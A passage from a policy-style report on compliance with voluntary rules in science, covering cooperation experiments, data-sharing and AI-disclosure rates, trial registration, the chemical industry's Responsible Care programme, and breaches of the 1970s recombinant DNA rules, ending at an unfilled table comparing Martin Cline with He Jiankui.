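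Neither the reward for keeping tokens nor the number of players grew during those ten rounds. Fehr and Gächter think that many people are conditional cooperators, who give only as long as others do. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional cooperation*, reviews evidence of this behaviour from both inside and outside the laboratory. An agreement among such people can decay even if the temptation to break it stays the same, because a few who never meant to comply are enough to discourage the rest.

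The same students also played ten rounds in which they could see what each group member had given and pay to fine one another. Each penalty point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Nobody could build a personal reputation for toughness, so a player who cared only about money would never have punished anyone, but many students did. Students with fixed partners now gave 18.2 tokens on average in the last round, and 82.5% of them gave everything. In these groups, players fined for giving less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time. Giving fell as soon as the researchers removed the fines.

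In the reshuffled groups, fines kept the last-round average at 12.3 tokens, but players never settled on a standard for how much to give. Only 14% chose even the most common contribution, 15 tokens. The groups with fixed partners converged on 20 without discussing it. Even without penalties of its own, a consensus statement might help people who seldom meet by setting out what they can fairly blame each other for.

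Fines also destroy money, and groups that used them at first earned less than groups without them. Students with fixed partners earned more with fines from the fourth round onward, but those in reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under penalties, using 84 participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023).

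In each of 30 rounds, the twelve members of a group chose between two regimes and then played the public goods game with whoever had made the same choice. Under one regime, they could reward each other or pay one token to take three from somebody else, and under the other they could do neither. In the original experiment, 37% chose the regime with penalties in the first round and 93% in the last. By then, members of that regime were giving 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning about 51 a round, while members of the other were giving 3.2 and earning about 42.

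The replication met all its preregistered criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64% of participants ended up under the regime with penalties, and in both Oxford and Warsaw participants under that regime did not earn clearly more than the others. In every laboratory they earned less than the others in the first round, so a group that judged penalties by their early results would have rejected them. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against applying the result to places with different cultural traditions or assuming that it would hold if punishing cost more.

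In this game, the shared project paid only people under the same regime, so those who avoided the penalties could not benefit from the contributions of those who accepted them. This limits how far the results apply to research, because a scientist who stays out of a moratorium still gets whatever safety the others' restraint provides, and his experiment can harm them too. The game is a better model of a funder's rules, because NIH can reserve its grants for institutions that accept its conditions, much as each group in the game kept the returns from its own project.

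### Talk and promises

Most scientific statements rely on words alone, and in experiments words do increase cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of this effect and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, that would lift an average player above roughly 84% of those who could not communicate. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, while written messages raised it by only 0.46. The effect was also stronger in larger groups.

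A small meeting like the one in Napa in 2015 resembles the face-to-face experiments. Publishing a statement is closer to sending a written message, but probably has a weaker effect, because players in the laboratory write to each other, while most readers of a statement never reply. Even speaking in person does not guarantee compliance. He Jiankui condemned premature human gene editing in front of colleagues weeks before he applied to do it.

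Some kinds of promise may do harm. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers made public statements before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Some forms of communication did not help players cooperate, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to an action, which surprised the researchers. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, an experiment with 246 students, found that competition led people to promise too much when nobody verified what they declared. Companies that describe their own precautions while competing for customers or investors are in a similar position.

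### Promises about a danger nobody can locate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, added a disaster to the public goods game, which otherwise has only a gradual loss. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each player 20 chips, ten of which cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten €1.00 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed too few, each player lost about €15. Before contributing, players proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, and neither was binding.

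Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had contributed. The researchers also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20.

| What players knew | Proposed total | Pledged total | Contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
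| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold promised more than those who did, but contributed only about half of what they promised. When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged, whereas 82% contributed less than their pledge when the threshold was unknown and the loss was known. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

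The incentives explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players contribute 15 chips each. The tenth player's 15 chips cost him €6 and save him €15, so he has a selfish reason to keep his word, and the others can see that he does. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary return, but an expensive chip costs €1.00. The chip is worth €2.00 to the ten players together, so the group should buy it, but no single player has a selfish reason to.

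Research on dangerous techniques often resembles the game with the unknown threshold. The 2015 summit statement drew a clear line at pregnancy, but nobody knows how much laboratory progress would make that line easy for an ordinary clinic to cross. Each laboratory can reasonably think that its own next paper makes little difference. Players who faced an unknown threshold used their proposals and pledges strategically, to get others to contribute. Scientists might likewise endorse an ambitious collective goal, hoping others will hold back, and then do much less themselves than it requires. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports that cooperation holds up when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails when it is wide. Measuring a danger more precisely could therefore strengthen an agreement even if the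 danger proved no greater than expected.

A vague warning still seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews earlier experiments and reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

Two of the 20 groups that knew the threshold failed. In each, a single player contributed far less than he or she had pledged, and everyone in the group bore the loss. These two players were only 1% of the 200 who knew the threshold. As the model of many independent deciders implies, very high compliance can give poor protection when a single breach is enough to cause the damage.

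### Review without penalties

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested what happens when nobody can fine those who break a promise, but everybody can see what they did and say what they think of it. The experiment put 195 students in groups of five. Each group chose a target, its members made pledges, and they then contributed chips in two stages. Each member was certain to lose €20 if the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. The chance of this loss fell steadily as contributions rose above 50, and reached zero only if the group gave all 100.

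In three of the four versions, players graded each other from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), the scale German schools use, and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the version, they did this before the contributions, between the two stages or after both. Grading led players to set higher targets and so to pledge more, but it had much less effect on what they gave. The best result came when players knew they would be graded at the end. They contributed 19% more than players in the version without grading, which cut the average chance of the loss from 84% to 62%. Each of these two versions had ten groups, and the difference in contributions could be due to chance (p = 0.112).

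Once players could see the contributions, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged more than to those who had contributed the same amount after a modest pledge. They graded themselves more leniently, giving their own conduct an average of 2.4 at the end and that of the others 3.6 (lower grades are better). Review could not restrain players who did not mind a bad grade. In the six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.7 players out of five gave almost nothing in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the eleven most successful groups. The cooperative players noticed and cut their own contributions in the second stage.

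Some other laboratory versions of pledge-and-review have raised cooperation more clearly, so the weak effect may depend on the design. Players here were also identified only by letters on a screen, and a bad grade had no effect on them after the experiment. Scientists have names and careers, which should make disapproval from colleagues hurt more. On the other hand, the players knew exactly what everybody had contributed, while outsiders reviewing a laboratory or a company often have to rely on what it reports. If the result applies to real agreements, public review without penalties will make promises more impressive before it improves conduct, and anyone who judges the system by the promises will overrate it.

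### How violations spread

In the public goods game, people may stop giving because they resent losing money to those who keep theirs. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) removed that motive in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*. Each of 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania started every round with $10, as did a charity the student chose. The student could give to the charity, take from it or leave the money alone, and no student's decision affected another student's earnings or charity. People in a separate survey agreed that taking was inappropriate, but more than two-fifths of the players took money in the first round.

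Over the next 19 rounds, players who learned nothing about the others took an average of 49 cents more than in the first round, a difference that could easily be chance. Players who saw what the rest of their small group did took $2.19 more. Seeing others take drove this increase. For every dollar that others took on average, a player gave about 24 cents less in the next round, while seeing others give had no measurable effect. Another experiment, with 174 students, gave some evidence that watching people take also makes taking seem less wrong, so that the norm itself weakens as well as obedience to it.

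In a third version, players also learned whether the others in their group had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. This trivial sign of similarity reduced the additional taking to 75 cents. Players still followed bad examples, though less strongly, and they also followed good ones. The effect was weakest in groups where only half the members had given the same answer. Bicchieri and colleagues admit that they did not run a version with randomly assigned labels, which would have shown whether similarity or just the extra information on the screen made the difference.

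The players in this experiment saw giving and taking equally clearly, and still responded mainly to the taking. Scientists, by contrast, hear about breaches but seldom see restraint, so they get mostly the kind of example that weakens a norm. Laboratories might help by regularly stating in public that they are holding back, provided that readers see the people in those laboratories as similar to themselves, which a fertility entrepreneur may not. Nobody punished the takers, so the experiment is better evidence about unpunished breaches than about those that end in prison.

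Field experiments have also found that violations spread among people who did not know they were being studied. In the best known, by Keizer and colleagues (2008) and cited by Bicchieri and colleagues, the researchers hung flyers on the handlebars of bicycles parked in a Dutch alley. When the wall was clean, 33% of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground. When the wall had graffiti on it, beside a sign forbidding graffiti, 69% did. Seeing that others had broken one rule made the cyclists readier to break another. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* studies this kind of effect and lists laboratory evidence that violations spread in games about lying, investment and sharing money. The Dutch experiment makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as an effect of computer screens and small groups. But littering is very different from breaking a research moratorium, since the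 cyclists had made no promise and could have complied with almost no effort.

### From ten students to a research field

Students in Zurich earned about $32 for two hours, and in Philadelphia only one randomly chosen player in each session received the amount he or she had decided to keep. A scientist who breaks a moratorium may stand to gain a career, a company or a place in history. Larger rewards would probably make cheating more common, but scientists also have much more to lose. Rounds also can't be converted into years, so the collapse of cooperation within ten rounds shows that the process exists but can't be used to estimate how long a real agreement will last.

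The fines probably worked better in the laboratory than they would among scientists. Fehr and Gächter's players knew exactly what everyone had done. They punished by typing a number, and the people they fined never learned who had fined them. He Jiankui's confidants had none of these advantages. Willingness to punish may be just as common among scientists but do little good if punishing means accusing a former student or a business partner by name.

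The researchers also fixed the membership of every experiment in advance. Everyone who could do harm had read the same instructions, had the same chance to speak where speaking was allowed, and was subject to any penalties that existed. Even players who chose the regime without penalties remained in the experiment and could see each round what they were missing. Outside the laboratory, an embryo-editing company founded ten years after a summit took no part in the discussion and made no pledge, and it may not care what the signatories think of it.

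## Measured compliance with voluntary rules in science and industry

Researchers can measure compliance with ordinary voluntary rules by checking how many people who made a promise kept it. They have done this for sharing data, disclosing AI use, registering clinical trials and reducing chemical pollution. They can't do the same for embryo editing, because nobody can count the scientists who considered editing an embryo for a pregnancy and decided against it.

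### Data "available on request"

Many journals require each article to state whether and how readers can get the underlying data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined 3,556 articles that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors said they would share their data, so the team asked for it. Only 254 authors (14%) replied, and 6.8% of the 1,792 sent the data.

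Most of the other authors never answered, but that doesn't mean they refused. The requests went out about two years after publication, and some must have reached dead addresses or people who had changed jobs. The 6.8% is therefore a better measure of how often a reader can expect to receive data than of how many authors were willing to share it. Still, Gabelica and colleagues concluded that authors who promised data were no more likely to provide it than authors who had promised nothing.

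A stricter data-sharing policy can increase the number of data-sharing statements without making more data available. Since July 2018, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many leading medical journals follow, has required reports of clinical trials to include such a statement. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 surgical trials from before the policy with 65 from after it. None of the earlier reports had a statement and 11 of the later ones did, but the researchers obtained data from two trials in each group. Six of the 11 statements said that the data were not available, which satisfied the rule. The other five told readers to email the trial team, but the researchers could not reach any of those teams. The samples are too small to rule out a modest improvement in data sharing.

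David Moher of the University of Toronto, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026), wants journals to stop accepting promises to share data on request, and to check access to the data before they accept a paper. Checking before acceptance matters because a journal has the most power over authors while they are waiting for its decision. Authors only have to keep a promise to share after publication, when they already have what they wanted.

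### Disclosing the use of AI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the major publishers quickly began requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) puts disclosure at one to two percent in the fields where it has been measured, and at 1.5% for medical manuscripts. It cites BaHammam's editorial *The Transparency Paradox* (2025), but the figure there is 1.7%, and it comes from an earlier study by Jonah Barrett, Richard Heng and Jordan Perchik. They examined 1,998 radiology papers, all in Elsevier journals, and found 34 that acknowledged using a language model.

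The 1.7% figure is cited as the rate for medicine, but it describes one specialty at one publisher. The estimate of real use is even less certain. UAB (2025), Perchik's university in Alabama, compared the 1.7% with surveys in which more than half of researchers reported using AI in their writing, but those researchers were not the people who wrote the 1,998 papers.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, nearly always one that required disclosure. Yet of 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text was searched, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI writing assistance. The study estimated actual use statistically, from the frequency of words that language models tend to overuse. This method gives a rough estimate of how much text in a large group of papers is AI-generated, but it cannot prove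 anything about a single paper. For early 2025, the estimated proportion of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

That ratio probably overstates the number of broken rules. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, while some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or an online form. They also could not distinguish light polishing by AI from wholesale drafting. The title of their paper is a little unfair to the journals, too, because only 27 of the 5,114 prohibited AI use. AI writing grew as fast in journals with policies as in those without, but most policies only asked authors to disclose their use of AI.

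In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research's ten journals. They first checked it on manuscripts written before ChatGPT, where it wrongly flagged 0.22% of abstracts. It flagged 23% of abstracts in 2024. Fewer than a quarter of authors at these journals disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

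In late 2023, the association also banned reviewers from using AI. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in the next quarter, then resumed its earlier rise. This is one of the few direct observations of a rule losing force over time, but the numbers are small.

Asking every author directly about AI use raises disclosure somewhat. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) counted the answers at the JAMA Network's medical journals, and *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) did the same at 49 BMJ Group journals. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR, where disclosure rates are far higher.

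| Papers | What authors had to do | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 75,172 papers in many fields, since 2023 (He and Bu) | Follow the journal's guidelines, if it had any | 0.1% |
| 1,998 radiology papers (BaHammam) | Follow the publisher's guidelines | 1.7% |
| 82,829 JAMA Network submissions, 2023–2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Answer a required question | 2.7% |
| 25,114 BMJ Group submissions, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Answer a required question | 5.7% |
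| 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Disclose in the paper or a checklist | 40% |
| 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Encouraged to add a separate section | 64% |

The conference figures show that low disclosure is not inevitable, even without strict enforcement. Computer scientists use these tools openly and have less reason to be embarrassed about them. But they mostly disclose harmless uses. Among the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. The 109 computer scientists whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought disclosure was much more necessary for synthetic data than for editing. Editing is surely more common, so concealment does not explain the whole gap between the two percentages. But 95 submissions contained the same statement word for word, which suggests that some authors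 used stock text instead of describing what they had done.

Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. BaHammam describes an experiment in which readers rated argumentative essays 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learned that AI had helped. Castellacci and colleagues cite this as a penalty on manuscripts. The experiment tested only essays, but the worry is easy to understand. Any harm from disclosure falls on the honest author alone, while readers and science as a whole benefit. In a *Nature* survey cited by *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 17% of mid-career researchers admitted that they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it.

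### Registering clinical trials

A company that runs five trials of a useless drug and publishes only the two that went well can make the drug look effective. Registration makes this harder because researchers enter each trial in a public database at the start, along with the outcome they will use to judge the treatment. The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. The law already required some trials to be registered, but many were not.

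In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials. From July 2005, new trials had to register before enrolling patients, and trials already under way had until 13 September. Deborah Zarin, who ran the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and two colleagues measured the policy's effect in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The registry had collected 13,153 trials in the five years before May 2005. By October it had 22,714, an increase of 73%, though part of this was a one-time rush to register older trials before the deadline.

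The editors had no legal power, but drug companies and academic researchers needed their journals. Checking compliance was also easy, since an editor only had to look up a registration number. Castellacci and colleagues write that researchers at first resented registration as a sign of distrust, but over about a decade came to see it as a mark of quality, largely because leading journals required and displayed it.

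Compliance improved less on the parts of trial registration that editors did not check. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on 323 trials published the year before in leading journals in three specialties. Only 45.5% had been registered, with a clearly stated main outcome, before the trial ended. Of these, 31% showed a discrepancy between the outcome they registered and the one they published. Many trials therefore had a registration number, which editors could easily see, but lacked the early and accurate record that the number was supposed to guarantee.

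A 2007 US law went further and required the sponsors of many trials to post their results, generally within a year of finishing. Monique Anderson and colleagues found in 2015 that only 13.4% of 13,327 trials likely to be covered by the law had done so on time, and 38.3% had done so at any point in up to five years. After regulators clarified the rules, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues examined 4,209 more recent trials and reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 40.9% had posted results on time and 63.8% had posted them at all. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* attributes poor compliance to weak enforcement, since many sponsors ignored the law and federal officials did little about it.

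Registering a trial takes little work and reveals little, whereas posting results takes more work and can expose a failed product, so the difference in compliance does not by itself show that journals are stronger than the law. The consequences of noncompliance also differed. A researcher with an unregistered trial risked losing a publication in a top journal, while a sponsor who withheld results could expect no penalty.

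### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public that every member had to adopt. For its first decade or so, nobody from outside checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that did not.

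Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which American factories report their releases of listed chemicals, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each factory's releases with those expected for its size and line of business, then checked whether member companies' factories improved faster than those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996.

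King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They attribute this to opportunism, because a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner production. The result alone doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, since those that joined differed from those that did not. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in a 2013 study of plants between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

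The same two economists found that membership substantially reduced accidents over the same period. This fits the incentives, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Most of the harm from routine emissions, however, falls on other people. Voluntary codes seem to work best when they tell members how to do something that already benefits them.

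From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, so a company could no longer rely entirely on its own word. The studies above cover the years before this change, so they are evidence only about how Responsible Care worked without certification. An auditor's approval of a company's procedures also does not certify that its emissions are low.

### From missing data to dangerous research

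In all four cases, compliance burdens the person who complies and mostly benefits others. Where compliance was poor, a breach was either hard to detect or had no consequences. Detection alone was not enough, since trial results went unreported even though anyone could see that they were missing from a public registry. The clearest success came when a gatekeeper could easily check compliance and withhold something that people badly wanted.

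These rates, including the 93% of authors who failed to send data they had promised to share, are poor forecasts of how often scientists would break a research moratorium. An author can break a promise to share data by ignoring an email, which takes no effort and almost never harms a career. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo takes money, skilled colleagues and months of deliberate work, and He Jiankui went to prison for it.

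Even a lower rate of breaches can be unacceptable when a single breach could cause a disaster. Partial compliance is more useful in trial reporting and pollution control. If 64% of trials report their results, doctors know much more than if none did, and each additional report helps. Pollution adds up across factories, so an industry's average matters.

Journals also have less control over dangerous research, because most of them first see an experiment after somebody has done it. The registration rule partly solves this by requiring researchers to register a trial before the first patient enrols. He Jiankui registered his trial only after the twins were born, so a journal that followed the rule would have had grounds to reject his paper, but too late to prevent the experiment. A funder can intervene before an experiment, but a company that would rather sell a procedure than publish it may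 need neither a funder nor a journal.

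## Case history: the recombinant DNA pause and the rules that replaced it

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different sources, often different species. Researchers usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and may also make the protein it codes for. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some of this work, and two years later NIH issued rules that it could enforce through its grants.

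Nobody is known to have broken the pause, but several people broke the NIH rules that replaced it. Cook-Deegan traced their cases in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a US commission that was considering in 1997 what to do about human cloning. He concluded that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals." He counted two violations of the rules, which is slightly too few. Curd (2016) mentions another offender, Ian Kennedy, in *Commentary on “…Let No One Split Asunder”*.

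### How the pause came about

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, said during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, one of her instructors, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and had to deal with much of what followed, recounts the episode in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

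Berg's decision to hold back did not bind anyone else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed how to splice genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry them into bacteria. Other laboratories soon asked for the plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some wanted them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. In April 1974 Berg and six colleagues met at MIT and drafted the letter that *Science* published in July.

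The letter asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama replied in a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of colleagues, promising to stop experiments of the first type that he had already begun. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, wished the authors had been less pompous.

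The pause probably held partly because it was short. The letter called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers were giving up only months of work. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers who hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag. He also thinks most of them were worried about the hazard.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the second day James Watson, who had helped launch the pause, called for it to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in the previous six months.

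Knowledge of the risk had changed little, but the 1974 letter also allowed the pause to end once there were adequate methods of containment, and the conference relied mainly on that condition. Participants discussed physical containment, such as secure laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria and carriers too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some of the safeguards that justified ending the pause still had to be built, including a safer virus that one group stayed up late to design on paper.

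On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Berg then called a vote on the organisers' full statement. Cohen objected that he could not support the statement without seeing its wording, and he, Watson and two or three others voted against it. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met within a day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

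NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976. They specified the laboratory precautions for each kind of experiment and allowed researchers to use a plasmid only after NIH had certified it.

### Whether the evidence justified relaxing the rules

The main fear at Asilomar was that an altered *E. coli* would escape and cause disease. By 1977, scientists had much better evidence about this risk. Participants at a conference in Falmouth that year dismissed the idea that the usual laboratory strain could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Tests at the University of Washington supported the safety of newer plasmids in weakened bacteria, and other researchers showed that organisms exchange genes in nature anyway.

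The relaxation came after this evidence. Fredrickson dates the first substantive loosening of the Asilomar agreements to the end of 1978. In the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, describes a rapid relaxation in the early 1980s. By about 1982 the committee had finished most of the work foreseen at Asilomar and left the remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters estimates that research was delayed by a total of two or three years at most.

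The changes to the rules were mostly justified, judged by whether someone had first learned something new about the risk. But there were also other pressures to relax the rules. Cook-Deegan writes that the first successes in cloning genes drew attention from possible risks to obvious benefits, and that scientists lobbied hard against legislation. Many of the people who judged the evidence also wanted to do the work. The new findings were about accidents, so they did little to reassure anyone worried about deliberate weapons.

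The 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, and Walters thinks this made proposed changes look like violations. The guidelines also restricted some of the experiments that could have measured the danger. By 1979 even Singer was complaining that the advisory committee was becoming a "ponderous" regulator. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported abolishing the committee and making the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chair, Ray Thornton, chose to loosen the rules further but keep the committee.

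### Rat insulin at UCSF

In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene by inserting it into a carrier, such as a plasmid, that bacteria would copy. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at UCSF who had been in the United States for six months, wanted to use a new plasmid called pBR322. In January a colleague told him by telephone that NIH's committee had approved it. Ullrich apparently did not know that he also had to wait for the NIH director to certify it.

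Ullrich learned of the problem at a laboratory meeting on 4 February, but the work continued until at least 3 March, by which time he had the gene. His department head, William Rutter, then telephoned NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the cloning with another plasmid after NIH certified it in April. The team announced its success in May.

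Nobody made a formal report. Rutter later testified that he had spoken to Stetten in a way meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The chair of UCSF's biosafety committee heard rumours through a laboratory technician in May, but the committee did not get the full story. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned NIH with questions in September and published the story on the 30th, about eight months after the unauthorised work began. UCSF and NIH investigated, the Senate held a hearing, and the official outcome was "no further action".

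The breach was harmless in itself, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmids NIH then allowed. The cover-up may have been worse than anyone realised in 1977. In December 1995 a federal judge in a patent case between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February and had kept purified DNA from the forbidden experiment. He also found that they had published its results as if they came from the permitted one. Even Ullrich agreed that one of the published sequences was very unlikely to have turned up twice by chance.

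The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate when he denied that commercial interests motivated the work. On 15 March 1977, four days before Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, his colleague Howard Goodman called Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded. Goodman wrote in his notes, "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved."

The judge held that the university could not enforce its insulin patent, which, if upheld, would be a far heavier penalty than any NIH had imposed. The findings were not final, because an appeal was pending when Cook-Deegan wrote. Still, a competitor with money at stake and a legal right to demand documents had uncovered much more than either official investigation. Competition had also helped with detection in 1977. After the first reports, The Harvard Crimson wrote that scientists in the field were questioning how UCSF had finished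 so quickly when a group at Harvard was taking considerably longer.

### A missing form at Harvard

Charles Thomas, a Harvard biochemist, had served on the committee that developed the guidelines, although he called the dangers "imaginary". In December 1977 he lost the use of his NIH money for recombinant DNA work because NIH did not have his signed agreement to follow the guidelines.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, had discovered the gap through a freedom-of-information request. According to Dahl, in *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*, Thomas had given the form to Harvard on 2 November, before the 15 November deadline, but it reached NIH only on 9 December. NIH sent investigators within days and let him keep spending its money on other research. After a five-month freeze, investigators at Harvard and NIH concluded that his laboratory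 had followed the rules throughout, though he admitted that he "misspoke" to Harvard's biosafety committee while pressing it to approve the laboratory.

Thomas lost five months of funding without breaking a laboratory rule, while the UCSF team broke one and kept its funding. A missing form is easy to spot, but finding out which plasmid a researcher used requires being in the laboratory or talking to people who were. NIH's office for recombinant DNA was by its own account "desperately understaffed", so it had more success catching paperwork violations than laboratory ones.

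### Cline's patients in Israel and Italy

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at UCLA, went much further. In May 1979 he asked the university's committee on human subjects to let him try gene therapy on patients with sickle-cell disease. He was still waiting for an answer in July 1980 when he treated a 21-year-old woman in Jerusalem and a 16-year-old girl in Naples, both with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. He mixed their cells with DNA carrying a working gene, irradiated some of their bone marrow to make room, and put the cells back. The UCLA committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Naples.

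The Israeli hospital had approved a version of the procedure without recombinant DNA. Cline used recombinant DNA without telling the hospital or the patients beforehand. He later said it was more likely to work and added no risk. But his mouse experiments had produced only weak, brief effects, under conditions he did not recreate in the patients. Both women survived for more than a decade, thanks to a different treatment.

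Rumours of the experiments spread among blood researchers. W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who wanted to develop gene therapy himself, told the agency's resident bioethicist, John Fletcher. Fletcher telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. NIH wrote to UCLA on 8 September to ask about the experiments, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October, about three months after the treatments.

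NIH completed its investigation in May 1981 and notified UCLA in January 1982 that it would withhold the remaining $162,283 of one grant. The federal Grant Appeals Board upheld the decision that August (*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340*, 1982). Cline also resigned as head of his department, lost other grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to certain new research proposals. Cook-Deegan calls the punishment "swift and fair". It seems fair but not swift, since it took eighteen months for Cline to learn that he would lose the grant.

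The case also shows that a funder's rules can cover research it did not pay for. Cline had paid for the treatments with non-federal money and carried them out abroad. But UCLA had agreed to apply federal rules to research by its staff, and the guidelines by then covered recombinant DNA work sponsored by any institution with NIH support. A researcher could escape these rules only by giving up his university post or hiding what he had done. Curd notes that NIH later closed another loophole. Cline had originally proposed to cut up the DNA so that it would no longer count as recombinant, and the revised rules also covered DNA derived from recombinant DNA.

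Cline resembles He Jiankui in several ways, although He's edits can pass to later generations.

| | Martin Cline | He Jiankui |
|---|---|---|
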